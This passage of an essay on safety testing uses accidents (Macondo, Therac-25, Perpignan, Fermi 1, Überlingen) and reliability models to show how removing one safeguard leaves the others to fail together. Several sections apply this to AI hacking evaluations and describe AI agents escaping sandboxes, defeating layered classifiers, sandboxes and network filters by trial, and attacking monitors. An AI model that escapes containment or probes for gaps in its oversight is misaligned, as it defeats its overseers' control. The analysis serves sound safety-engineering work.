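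The pressure of a column of fluid, in psi, is about 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its depth in feet. BP's plan replaced mud of about 14 pounds per gallon with seawater of 8.6, down to 8,367 feet below sea level. This reduced the pressure at that depth by roughly 0.052 × (14 − 8.6) × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi.

To set up the test, the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up past the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor that can close off the well in an emergency. They closed one of these valves, the annular preventer, a rubber ring that seals the space around the drill pipe, so that the weight of the mud above would not press on the well below. Then they released, or "bled", the remaining pressure through the top of the drill pipe and closed the pipe. If the cement was sound, the pressure should have stayed at zero. They also took readings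 from the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer.

| Time | What the crew did | What happened | What they should have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the annular preventer | Drill pipe at 2,325 psi | About 1,600 psi |
| 4:58 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe and closed it | Pressure fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 psi | Zero, with no rise |
| 5:26 p.m. | Bled it again after tightening the preventer | About 15 barrels of water came out and pressure fell to zero, then rose to 773 psi | Three to five barrels, then zero |
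| 5:53 p.m. | Bled it through the kill line | Pressure fell almost to zero, then rose to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes | Zero, with no rise |
| From about 7:15 p.m. | Bled the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line at zero, drill pipe still at 1,400 psi | Zero on both |

At about 5:10 the crew noticed fluid leaking down past the annular preventer, which could explain the early readings. They tightened the preventer and topped up the mud above it, but the pressure kept rising after they had fixed the leak. The only explanation left was that oil or gas was entering the well through the cement.

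According to three BP employees, Transocean's Jason Anderson attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above the rubber preventer pressed on it and passed pressure into the well. Anderson died in the accident, and Transocean disputes the employees' accounts, although the three accounts agree with one another. Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, bleeding the pipes would have removed the pressure.

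BP's two well site leaders, the company's representatives in charge on the rig, were uneasy enough to order another test. They ran this one on the kill line, partly because BP's permit application had named that line. The kill line stayed at zero, and they accepted this as a pass even though the drill pipe was at 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same well, so they should have given the same result.

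The false zero may have come from a shortcut in the preparations. Drillers put a buffer fluid called a spacer between mud and seawater to stop them mixing. BP used 454 barrels of spacer, more than twice the usual amount, and it consisted of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever used or tested this material as a spacer, and concluded that BP chose it to avoid the cost of disposing of it on shore as hazardous waste. Some of it leaked below the preventer and may have clogged the kill line, although a wrongly closed valve or solidified gas could also explain the false zero.

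There was no written rule for which results counted as a failure. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and nobody on the rig had calculated how much fluid should come out. Bob Kaluza, one of the well site leaders, later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Apparently nobody called the engineers on shore for advice during the test, either. At about 8 p.m. the crew went back to replacing mud with seawater. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

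The cement had already failed before the test, which detected the failure clearly and more than once. The test caused the first drop in pressure, but BP was going to lower the pressure that evening anyway to leave the well. While the annular preventer stayed closed, it limited what could come up the well. The blowout happened after the test, when the crew removed more mud because they thought the cement had passed.

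The test created false reassurance because the preparations for it put material into the well that could block a gauge line, and the crew then relied on that gauge. They may have been no worse off than if they had skipped the test, but without it nobody could have cited a zero reading as evidence that the cement was sound.

### Was the danger there already?

Supporters of reduced-safeguard testing can object that a test only finds dangers that were already there, so it shouldn't be blamed for an accident. This is largely right about latent faults. The cement at Macondo was bad before anyone tested it. The Apollo wiring was vulnerable before the countdown, and the review board warned that the same kinds of defects would have endangered later missions. Calling off either test would have left the fault in place, perhaps to be encountered in a worse situation, such as a fire in space, where the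 crew would have had nowhere to go.

When a test exposes an existing defect, the risk the test adds depends on when the defect would otherwise have mattered. Suppose a backup has a hidden defect that causes harm only in an event that happens about once in 50 years, so the chance of harm in any one year is about 2 per cent. If testers deliberately produce that event without any other protection, harm is certain. They did not create the defect, but their test created nearly all of that year's risk. At Macondo, by contrast, the crew was going to rely on the cement within hours anyway, so the test added little risk.

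A test creates a hazard, rather than just revealing one, when the dangerous state exists only because of the test. ExploitGym is a fairly clear example. The models' hacking ability existed beforehand, and the test could reveal it. But OpenAI's ordinary customers did not have an agent that combined that ability with an instruction to exploit software and no classifier to block it. OpenAI created that combination for the test. Thieves might one day do the same, but the risk to outsiders during the test still came from OpenAI's decision to run it.

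Chernobyl is less clear, because the reactor could have reached a similar state without any test.

Even when a hazard already exists, testers can often find it more safely. After the Apollo fire, engineers built a full-scale model of the cabin, arranged combustible material in it as in the real spacecraft, and ignited the material with a hot wire. NASA's board reported that the timing and pressure closely matched those of the accident. If engineers had burned such a model before January 1967, they could have learned how dangerous the cabin was without putting anyone inside.

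## Why can a remaining protection fail, or make matters worse?

When testers switch off one safeguard, they rely on the others to work as designed. The others can fail or make matters worse in four ways. The missing safeguard may have been hiding a fault in another one. A protection may depend on several inputs that can all be wrong together. A protection may itself be dangerous, as Chernobyl's emergency shutdown was. Two protections that each work correctly may trigger opposite actions. Each accident below shows one of these flaws, though most real accidents involve more than one problem.

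### A fault that another safeguard masked

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could fire electrons at tumours near the skin or X-rays at deeper ones. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer, and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Some of that software came from the older machines, but AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used routines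 from the Therac-20.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. Making X-rays takes a much stronger beam than treating a patient with electrons directly. One part of the program had already set up the beam from her first entry and did not recheck the entry. Another part moved the equipment in the beam's path to the position for electrons. The software seems to have had no check that the two settings matched.

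The patient was due to receive 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so when the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, she told the machine to continue. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died of complications five months later.

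AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital began using it again on 7 April, and four days later the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

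The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, fuses and circuit breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students arrived, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the school, traced the problem to the unusual ways students edited the settings. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner describe the error as just a nuisance.

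Every blown fuse was evidence that the software was unsafe by itself, but people treated it as an annoyance. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. The software's clean record on a machine with interlocks cannot support such a low estimate for a machine without them.

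This bug should not be blamed for all six overdoses. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual software errors did not make the machine safe, because complex software will always contain more. They think designers have to keep the whole system safe despite such errors, as the Therac-20's hardware did. After the recall in 1987, AECL added hardware safeguards. Hardware is a less certain remedy today. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson notes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

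Before testers remove a safeguard, they should check whether it has been acting regularly. If it has, something in the underlying system keeps triggering it, and they should find out what. For an AI model's classifier, they would check the log of blocked outputs.

### Sensors that agreed and were wrong

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on a check flight. XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft and was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The programme included a check of the aircraft's protection against stalling.

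A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A320's computers normally limit this angle, whatever the pilot does with the controls. They get it from three sensors on the fuselage. If one sensor gives a wrong reading, the computers reject it because the other two agree.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft but did not cover the sensors, although the procedure required it. David and Sartorius (2011), of the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, report in *Hands across the sea* that a little water entered two of the sensors. It froze during the cruise and locked them at identical values. When two of three sensors are stuck in agreement, comparing the three readings selects the wrong value.

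The frozen sensors disabled the stall protection and also made the pilots' displays show the wrong speeds for when it should begin to act. The crew was therefore testing the protection against a reference based on the same bad data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did not know the sensors had frozen.

Air traffic controllers had refused some of the planned manoeuvres because they were not in the flight plan, so the crew improvised. At about 4,000 feet, during the approach to land, they reduced thrust and waited for the protection to activate, but it did not. The stall warning eventually sounded, indicating that the third sensor was working, and the captain added thrust and lowered the nose.

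By then another automatic system had made recovery harder. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal part of the tail to its full nose-up position. The flight controls then changed to a more basic mode without automatic trim, and nobody reset the tail by hand. The extra thrust and speed pushed the nose up past 50 degrees. The aircraft climbed about 1,000 feet, fell and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

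David and Sartorius write that the crew was "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections. A pilot who is checking a protection has to allow for its failure by choosing a speed at which to stop waiting for it to activate and leaving enough height to recover. On an ordinary flight the frozen sensors might have done no harm, since pilots keep well above stalling speed. For the check, the crew removed that margin before anyone had established that the protection worked.

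More sensors of the same type, rinsed in the same way, might not have helped. Similarly, if two monitors both rely on an AI agent's own log, they could report the same false account of what the agent did. A second monitor is more useful if it gets its data from another source, such as network traffic.

### A safety plate that blocked the coolant

Fermi 1, in Michigan, was a nuclear reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Late in its design, somebody raised the possibility that molten fuel from a damaged core would collect at the bottom of the vessel and start a new chain reaction. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), the designers installed a cone-shaped structure to guide the incoming sodium and spread out any molten fuel, and they covered it with six thin plates of zirconium, which has a high melting point. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy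 group critical of the nuclear industry, but the plant's own reports confirm the main facts about the plates.

Two of the plates came loose. The sodium carried them upward and pressed at least one against the underside of the core, where it blocked the flow to some of the fuel. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) cites later calculations and experiments that put the blockage at about 97 per cent for the two worst-affected fuel assemblies.

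The operators had warnings in June 1966, when the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected, and in August, when it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. They suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to see whether the high readings would move with them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit,’ America’s nuclear power industry faces* (2016), the loose plates drifted about and blocked the flow only some of the time. This may have made the readings harder to interpret.

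On 5 October 1966, while the operators were slowly raising the power as part of the plant's test programme, two fuel assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut down the reactor. Accounts of the power at that moment range from 15 to 50 per cent of the maximum. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico* (Tashimo, 1970) gives 31 megawatts of heat, about 15 per cent of the 200 the plant was licensed to produce. According to *Fermi*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no abnormal release reached the environment, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

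Engineers took more than two years to find the likely cause of the blockage. They removed one bent plate from the vessel in March 1968 and believed that the other five were still in place. When they drained the sodium that November, they found that a second plate had come loose and lodged under the core's support plate. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, thought this broader, flatter piece was more likely to have caused the blockage, although nobody knew when it had come off.

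The engineers removed the remaining plates and did not replace them. Lochbaum reports that they had since decided that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were meant for, could not happen. If they were right, the plates had added a hazard while protecting against an impossible accident. He criticizes the design review because nobody asked what would happen if a plate broke loose. The question needs no advanced theory, but reviewers are less likely to ask it about a part whose only purpose is safety.

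Fermi 1 fits the definition of a second-order design flaw only loosely, because no other safeguard had hidden the weakness of the plates. The case still matters to anyone planning a test, because a compensating measure can itself break, leak or get in the way.

### Two protections with opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point over Überlingen, in southern Germany, at 36,000 feet. They had two protections against a collision. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart, and both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

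The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on it. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders, and TCAS did not take his orders into account. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the international and national rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews had no clear guidance on which order took priority.

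The contradiction could go unnoticed as long as controllers acted in time. TCAS gives orders only when two aircraft are already dangerously close, so it and a prompt controller rarely give orders at the same moment. That night, maintenance on the Zurich centre's radar system had left the controller without the usual on-screen warning of a conflict. He was alone at two workstations. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to call him, but the telephone lines were also out of service. The work wasn't planned as a test, but it removed several safeguards at once and left the last two, the controller and TCAS, giving orders at the same time, which they seldom did.

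A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a Japanese controller mixed up two airliners and told one to descend although the TCAS instruction was to climb. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the international rules made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

The new rule took little work compared with redesigning either system. An AI evaluation can contain the same kind of conflict. Suppose one automatic control deletes a sandbox as soon as it detects an escape, while another preserves the sandbox so investigators can trace where the agent went. Both controls are reasonable, so the testers need to decide in advance which takes priority.

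### What Reason's model explains

Reason's Swiss cheese model helps explain how flaws like these last so long. Latent conditions can make mistakes more likely, for instance through poor training or bad equipment, or they can leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Reason compares active failures, such as a pilot's mistake, to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time, but more will come until somebody drains the swamp, which stands for the latent conditions.

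David and Sartorius sorted the causes of the Perpignan accident into active and latent failures. They traced the accident to a decision in 2006 to require "test flights" when the aircraft changed hands, and to base the programme on a manual that Airbus used for its own customer acceptance flights. The crew lacked training for such flights, and few regulations covered them. The rinse was an active failure, but it drew attention to a latent one. When manufacturers tested whether the sensors were watertight, they could mount them differently from how they sit on an aircraft. The investigators did not think this difference had contributed to the accident, but they still called it a safety loophole.

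This way of looking at accidents helps investigators find problems to fix beyond the actions of the last person who touched the controls. The risk is that they can always find problems to arrange into a row of holes after an accident, because any large organisation has some understaffing, some awkward procedures and some old decisions that look doubtful. The model does not identify beforehand which of these will matter.

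The Swiss cheese model also treats each protection as a passive barrier. At Überlingen, the accident could happen without a flaw in either protection, because the problem was how the two worked together. At Fermi 1, part of a protection came loose and became the hazard. Reason devoted a chapter to "dangerous defences" in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, but the familiar drawing of an arrow passing through holes leaves such cases out.

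### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow centred his theory on interactions. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that serious accidents are unavoidable in some technologies.

Perrow counts equipment, designs, procedures, operators, supplies and the surroundings as parts of a system. No amount of care can prevent all failures in these parts, but most single failures do little harm because designers have allowed for them.

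Perrow uses the term interactive complexity for systems in which failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. In an assembly line, one stage feeds the next and a stoppage is easy to see. In a nuclear plant, one component may serve several purposes, pipes and cables for unrelated systems run close together, and operators infer what is happening from indirect measurements. Two small failures can then produce symptoms that make no sense to the operators, who may take an action that would be right for the situation they think they are in but makes the real one worse.

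Some systems also leave little time or slack for recovery, which Perrow calls tight coupling. The process keeps going by itself, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there are few substitutes for a missing part. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, a problem in one department rarely causes another to fail. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can at least understand what is going wrong.

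If a system has both properties, some combination of failures will eventually spread faster than people can understand it. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident because it follows from the nature of the system, even though it may happen only once in many decades.

Safety devices are not a simple solution, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. Counting the possible pairs illustrates the problem, although Perrow's argument does not depend on this calculation. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten protections form 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. Most of these pairs will never matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. Perrow used Fermi 1 as one of his examples. He also pointed out that people may give up the added safety for another benefit, as when ships with radar sail faster through fog.

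Perrow argued that better management cannot fully solve the problem either, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires people to follow central orders quickly and exactly, but complexity requires those on the spot to investigate and use their judgement. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest.

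The accident near Perpignan fits his description most closely. A careless rinse, a refused manoeuvre, a trimmed tail and a change of control mode were each manageable, but the crew had only seconds to work out how they fitted together. The Therac-25 fits less well. Its overdoses were baffling at first, but the main problem was that the machine lacked a protection its predecessor had, and a competent review of the software could have found the danger before any patient was hurt.

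### Replies to Perrow

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant all ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

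They found that these organisations could change their structure as conditions changed. On a carrier, the chain of command governed routine work, but when the flight deck became busy, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant experience. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also trained constantly, kept extra staff and equipment, and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. If authority can shift like this, Perrow's dilemma between central and local control is less severe than he thought.

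These observations show that organisation matters a great deal, but they do not refute the claim that accidents are unavoidable. Perrow's theory predicts that disasters will be rare, so a few decades without one are consistent with it. The researchers also chose organisations that were already successful, so they could not show that the same habits would have prevented accidents elsewhere. In 2009, Leveson and three colleagues added that some of the examples were less complex or tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and keeps wide gaps between aircraft so that one error does not spread.

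A more damaging criticism is that Perrow's categories are hard to test. He placed technologies on his chart largely by judgement, without a scale that other researchers could use to reproduce his results. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that the concepts were too vague and that the theory covered very few accidents. Perrow himself did not count the Bhopal chemical leak or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as the type of accident his theory describes. Hopkins later disputed even Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open similarly at another American plant 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached the operators, so the accident looks more like the result of bad communication than of an incomprehensible interaction.

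In 2001, Frederick Wolf tried to measure what Perrow described by comparing American oil refineries. He found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports the idea that complexity raises risk, but not the stronger claim that good design and management cannot reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

The point about safety devices is easier to check, and the record mostly counts against pessimism. The US road safety agency attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal air bags inflating in low-speed crashes, and many of the dead were children or adults sitting too close. It also estimates that frontal air bags saved about 50,000 US lives between 1987 and 2017. Manufacturers reduced the force of the bags after the early deaths, and nearly all the fatal cases involved older designs. Similarly, TCAS contributed to the Überlingen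 collision but has prevented others, and a rule change dealt with the conflict that Überlingen had exposed.

Some protections worked even in the accidents this section describes. The Therac-20's circuits kept a dangerous bug from hurting anyone. At Fermi 1, radiation monitors triggered the ventilation dampers to close, and the damage stayed inside the plant. Perrow was right that each new protection brings new interactions, but that is a reason to examine the interactions rather than leave the protection out.

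A protection's long record of good results depends on the conditions in which it was used. The good record of air bags came from ordinary crashes, mostly with belted adults, and the early air bag deaths were disproportionately among people outside that pattern. A test with reduced safeguards also puts the remaining protections in unusual conditions, so their past success is weaker evidence that they will work.

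## Why do layers of protection fail together?

If three layers of protection each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together on one demand in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001). This calculation, the product rule, explains much of the appeal of defence in depth. Engineers can combine a few ordinary barriers instead of building one that is nearly perfect.

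The rule works only if each layer is equally likely to fail whether or not the others have failed. Otherwise, the second figure must be the chance that the second layer fails when the first already has, and the third figure must be the chance that the last layer fails when both of the others have. If each of those two chances is one in two, all three layers fail on one demand in 400.

### Shared causes

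The most obvious reason layers fail together is that one cause affects all of them. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines near Jakarta after flying into volcanic ash, and the engines restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. Having four engines protects an aircraft well against a worn part in one of them, but all four take in the same air. Most shared causes are more ordinary, and in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries the main ones have been design and maintenance errors, such as the rinse that led to the frozen sensors near Perpignan.

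The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, puts a number on the problem. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every layer at once, and the rest affect each layer separately. If a layer fails on a demand with probability q, then n such layers all fail with a probability of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and β = 10 per cent, the probability that a shared cause makes every layer fail is 0.001. For three layers, separate causes add 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. All three layers therefore fail together on about one demand in 1,000, roughly a thousand times as often as the product rule would give.

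| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10 per cent of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

After the second layer, more layers of the same kind add almost no protection, because the probability that all the layers fail cannot drop below βq. Cutting the shared part from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help far more, since three layers would then all fail on about one demand in 10,000. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* proposes a "redundancy–relevance boundary", a design aid that shows how much redundancy is worth having at different rates of common-cause failure.

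The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, whereas at Perpignan one of the three sensors kept working. Engineers also have to estimate β from past failures, and where those are rare they sometimes use figures from another industry.

### Which layer a test removes

A reduced-safeguard test usually leaves several layers in place, and the risk it adds depends on which one it removes. Suppose an AI agent works behind a classifier, a sandbox and a network filter, each of which fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The classifier fails independently of the other two. The sandbox and the network filter share 10 per cent of their failures because they rely on the same software, much as parts of OpenAI's test environment relied on a shared service.

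The sandbox and the filter fail together on one demand in 925. The classifier misses one in 100 of those, so all three layers fail on about one demand in 93,000. If the testers remove the filter, the classifier and the sandbox fail together on one demand in 10,000, about nine times as often as all three layers did. If they remove the classifier instead, the remaining layers fail together on one demand in 925, or 100 times as often. All three layers have the same failure rate, so the testers could not tell from those rates alone that the classifier was the worst one to switch off.

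The testers then have to multiply the chance that an attempt succeeds by the number of attempts. Suppose that agents in ordinary use make 100 attempts a year that only these layers can stop. With all three layers working, an attempt succeeds about once in 925 years. A hacking evaluation without the classifier might produce 10,000 attempts, of which about 11 would succeed. Removing the classifier multiplies the expected number of escapes by 100, and the extra attempts multiply it by another 100.

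These figures are averages, and actual escapes may come in clusters. If the shared cause is a persistent flaw in the software, an agent that finds it can use it repeatedly, whereas nearly every attempt fails if there is no such flaw. The test may also raise β above the engineers' estimate, because it can trigger faults that played no part in the ordinary operation on which they based it.

### Demands that are hard for every layer

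Layers can fail together even when they share no parts and nothing outside affects them all, because some demands are hard for every layer. Software researchers worked this out while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

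The model in Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explains why they often don't. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on the input x. The failure rate of a single version is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. If two teams work without any contact, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

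P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product rule's prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero; otherwise it is positive, and joint failures are more common than the product rule predicts.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each version fails on half of the hard inputs, and no version fails on the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 200. The product rule predicts that two versions will fail together on one input in 40,000, but they actually fail together on one in 400. For three versions, the prediction is one in 8 million and the true figure is one in 800.

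If a tester uses only the hard inputs, all three versions fail together one time in eight. The versions haven't changed, but the test no longer includes the easy inputs that made them look reliable. Capability evaluations similarly favor hard tasks, since a task that every model handles easily reveals little about the strongest ones.

Taking a majority vote can make failure more likely. If each version fails on a particular input 80 per cent of the time, at least two out of three fail on it about 90 per cent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are better than one. But any one safeguard can usually stop the event, so in this model an extra safeguard cannot increase the chance that all of them fail.

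*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. For example, if every team uses the same test cases, they will tend to remove the same faults and miss the same ones.

### Twenty-seven programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

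All the students worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California, Irvine, about 3,000 miles away. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their output with that of another program already tested on several million cases. The cases represented unusual events, and the researchers estimated that a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

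Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

One pair of programs failed together 325 times, when they would have done so about twice if their failures had been independent. The program from Virginia failed 2,297 times in total, and the one from Irvine failed 936 times. The researchers had wondered whether similar teaching would explain shared mistakes, but every common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

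Anyone might have made some of the mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the computer's rounding made them differ in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever it made the second program fail, the first failed too.

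Redundancy still helped. In a later comparison, the researchers reported that a single program failed about once in 1,400 cases, while groups of three failed about once in 25,000. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed only about once in a million cases, so the product rule would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

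Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was too small and its programming too casual. They said the versions had been badly tested, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. UCLA's own project, with six programs, each in a different language, had found few identical faults.

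Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults, but a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. UCLA had not tested whether its programs failed independently. Its specification had also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

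The best support for the result came from a larger project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Researchers led by NASA, including one of the UCLA critics, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many correlated failures.

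The criticism about students is harder to dismiss, because all these experiments used them. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes would not necessarily be more varied. One participant with over ten years of professional experience produced faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. The programs were also only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence had failed in this case and that designers of critical systems should not take it for granted.

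For the most critical systems, there may be no practical way to check whether layers of protection fail independently. US aviation rules require some failures to occur less than about once in a billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

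### An opponent that searches for gaps

All the calculations so far assume that demands arrive at random, but an intelligent opponent looks for the demands that the protections handle badly. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) distinguishes safety engineers at nuclear sites, who mostly deal with natural hazards and human error, from security planners, who face people who may think of an attack that the designers never considered.

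A combination lock shows how much searching can change the odds. If a lock has three dials with 100 positions each, a random setting opens it one time in a million. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can solve them one at a time in at most 300 tries. The dials are still statistically independent and the lock has as many combinations as before, but the thief succeeds because each failed attempt provides information for the next one.

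An AI agent in a hacking evaluation can search for a way through the layers of protection, and its task encourages it to. It may try thousands of variations, and an error message can show which layer stopped it. The chance that a random action passes every layer is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will escape.

Some defences still help against an agent that searches for weaknesses. If a layer raises an alarm and somebody ends the run after the first suspicious attempt, the agent can't learn much from being blocked. The agent also has limited time and skill. Three layers with different weaknesses take more work to defeat than three with the same weakness, because a method that gets past one may not help against the next.

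A layer's failure rate therefore depends on the opponent. Bunn notes that guards who could reliably stop three attackers might be badly outmatched by ten. Nuclear regulators specify a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and stage mock attacks to test whether it can. Evaluators who say that a sandbox is secure should likewise say which models it is secure against, since its record with weaker models is weak evidence of how it will hold against a stronger one.

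### Can extra protection reduce safety?

Protections that fail together are less useful than they look, but they are usually still better than nothing. After the attacks of September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. But the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could even make the sites less secure.

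He gave three reasons. An added part can fail in a way that disables everything else, as when a newly hired guard secretly works for the attackers. People may also make less effort when they think others will deal with a problem, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks, as when ships sailed faster through fog once they had radar.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates the first reason with aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an engine stops without catching fire on one flight in 100, and catches fire and destroys the aircraft on one in 10,000. The chance of losing the aircraft is then about 1 in 99 with one engine and 1 in 3,300 with two. A third engine brings no improvement, and with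 four the chance rises to 1 in 2,500.

In an AI test, a monitoring program that needs access to the sandbox could similarly give an agent one more thing to attack. If the monitor has wide permissions, a break-in there may be worse than a direct escape from the sandbox.

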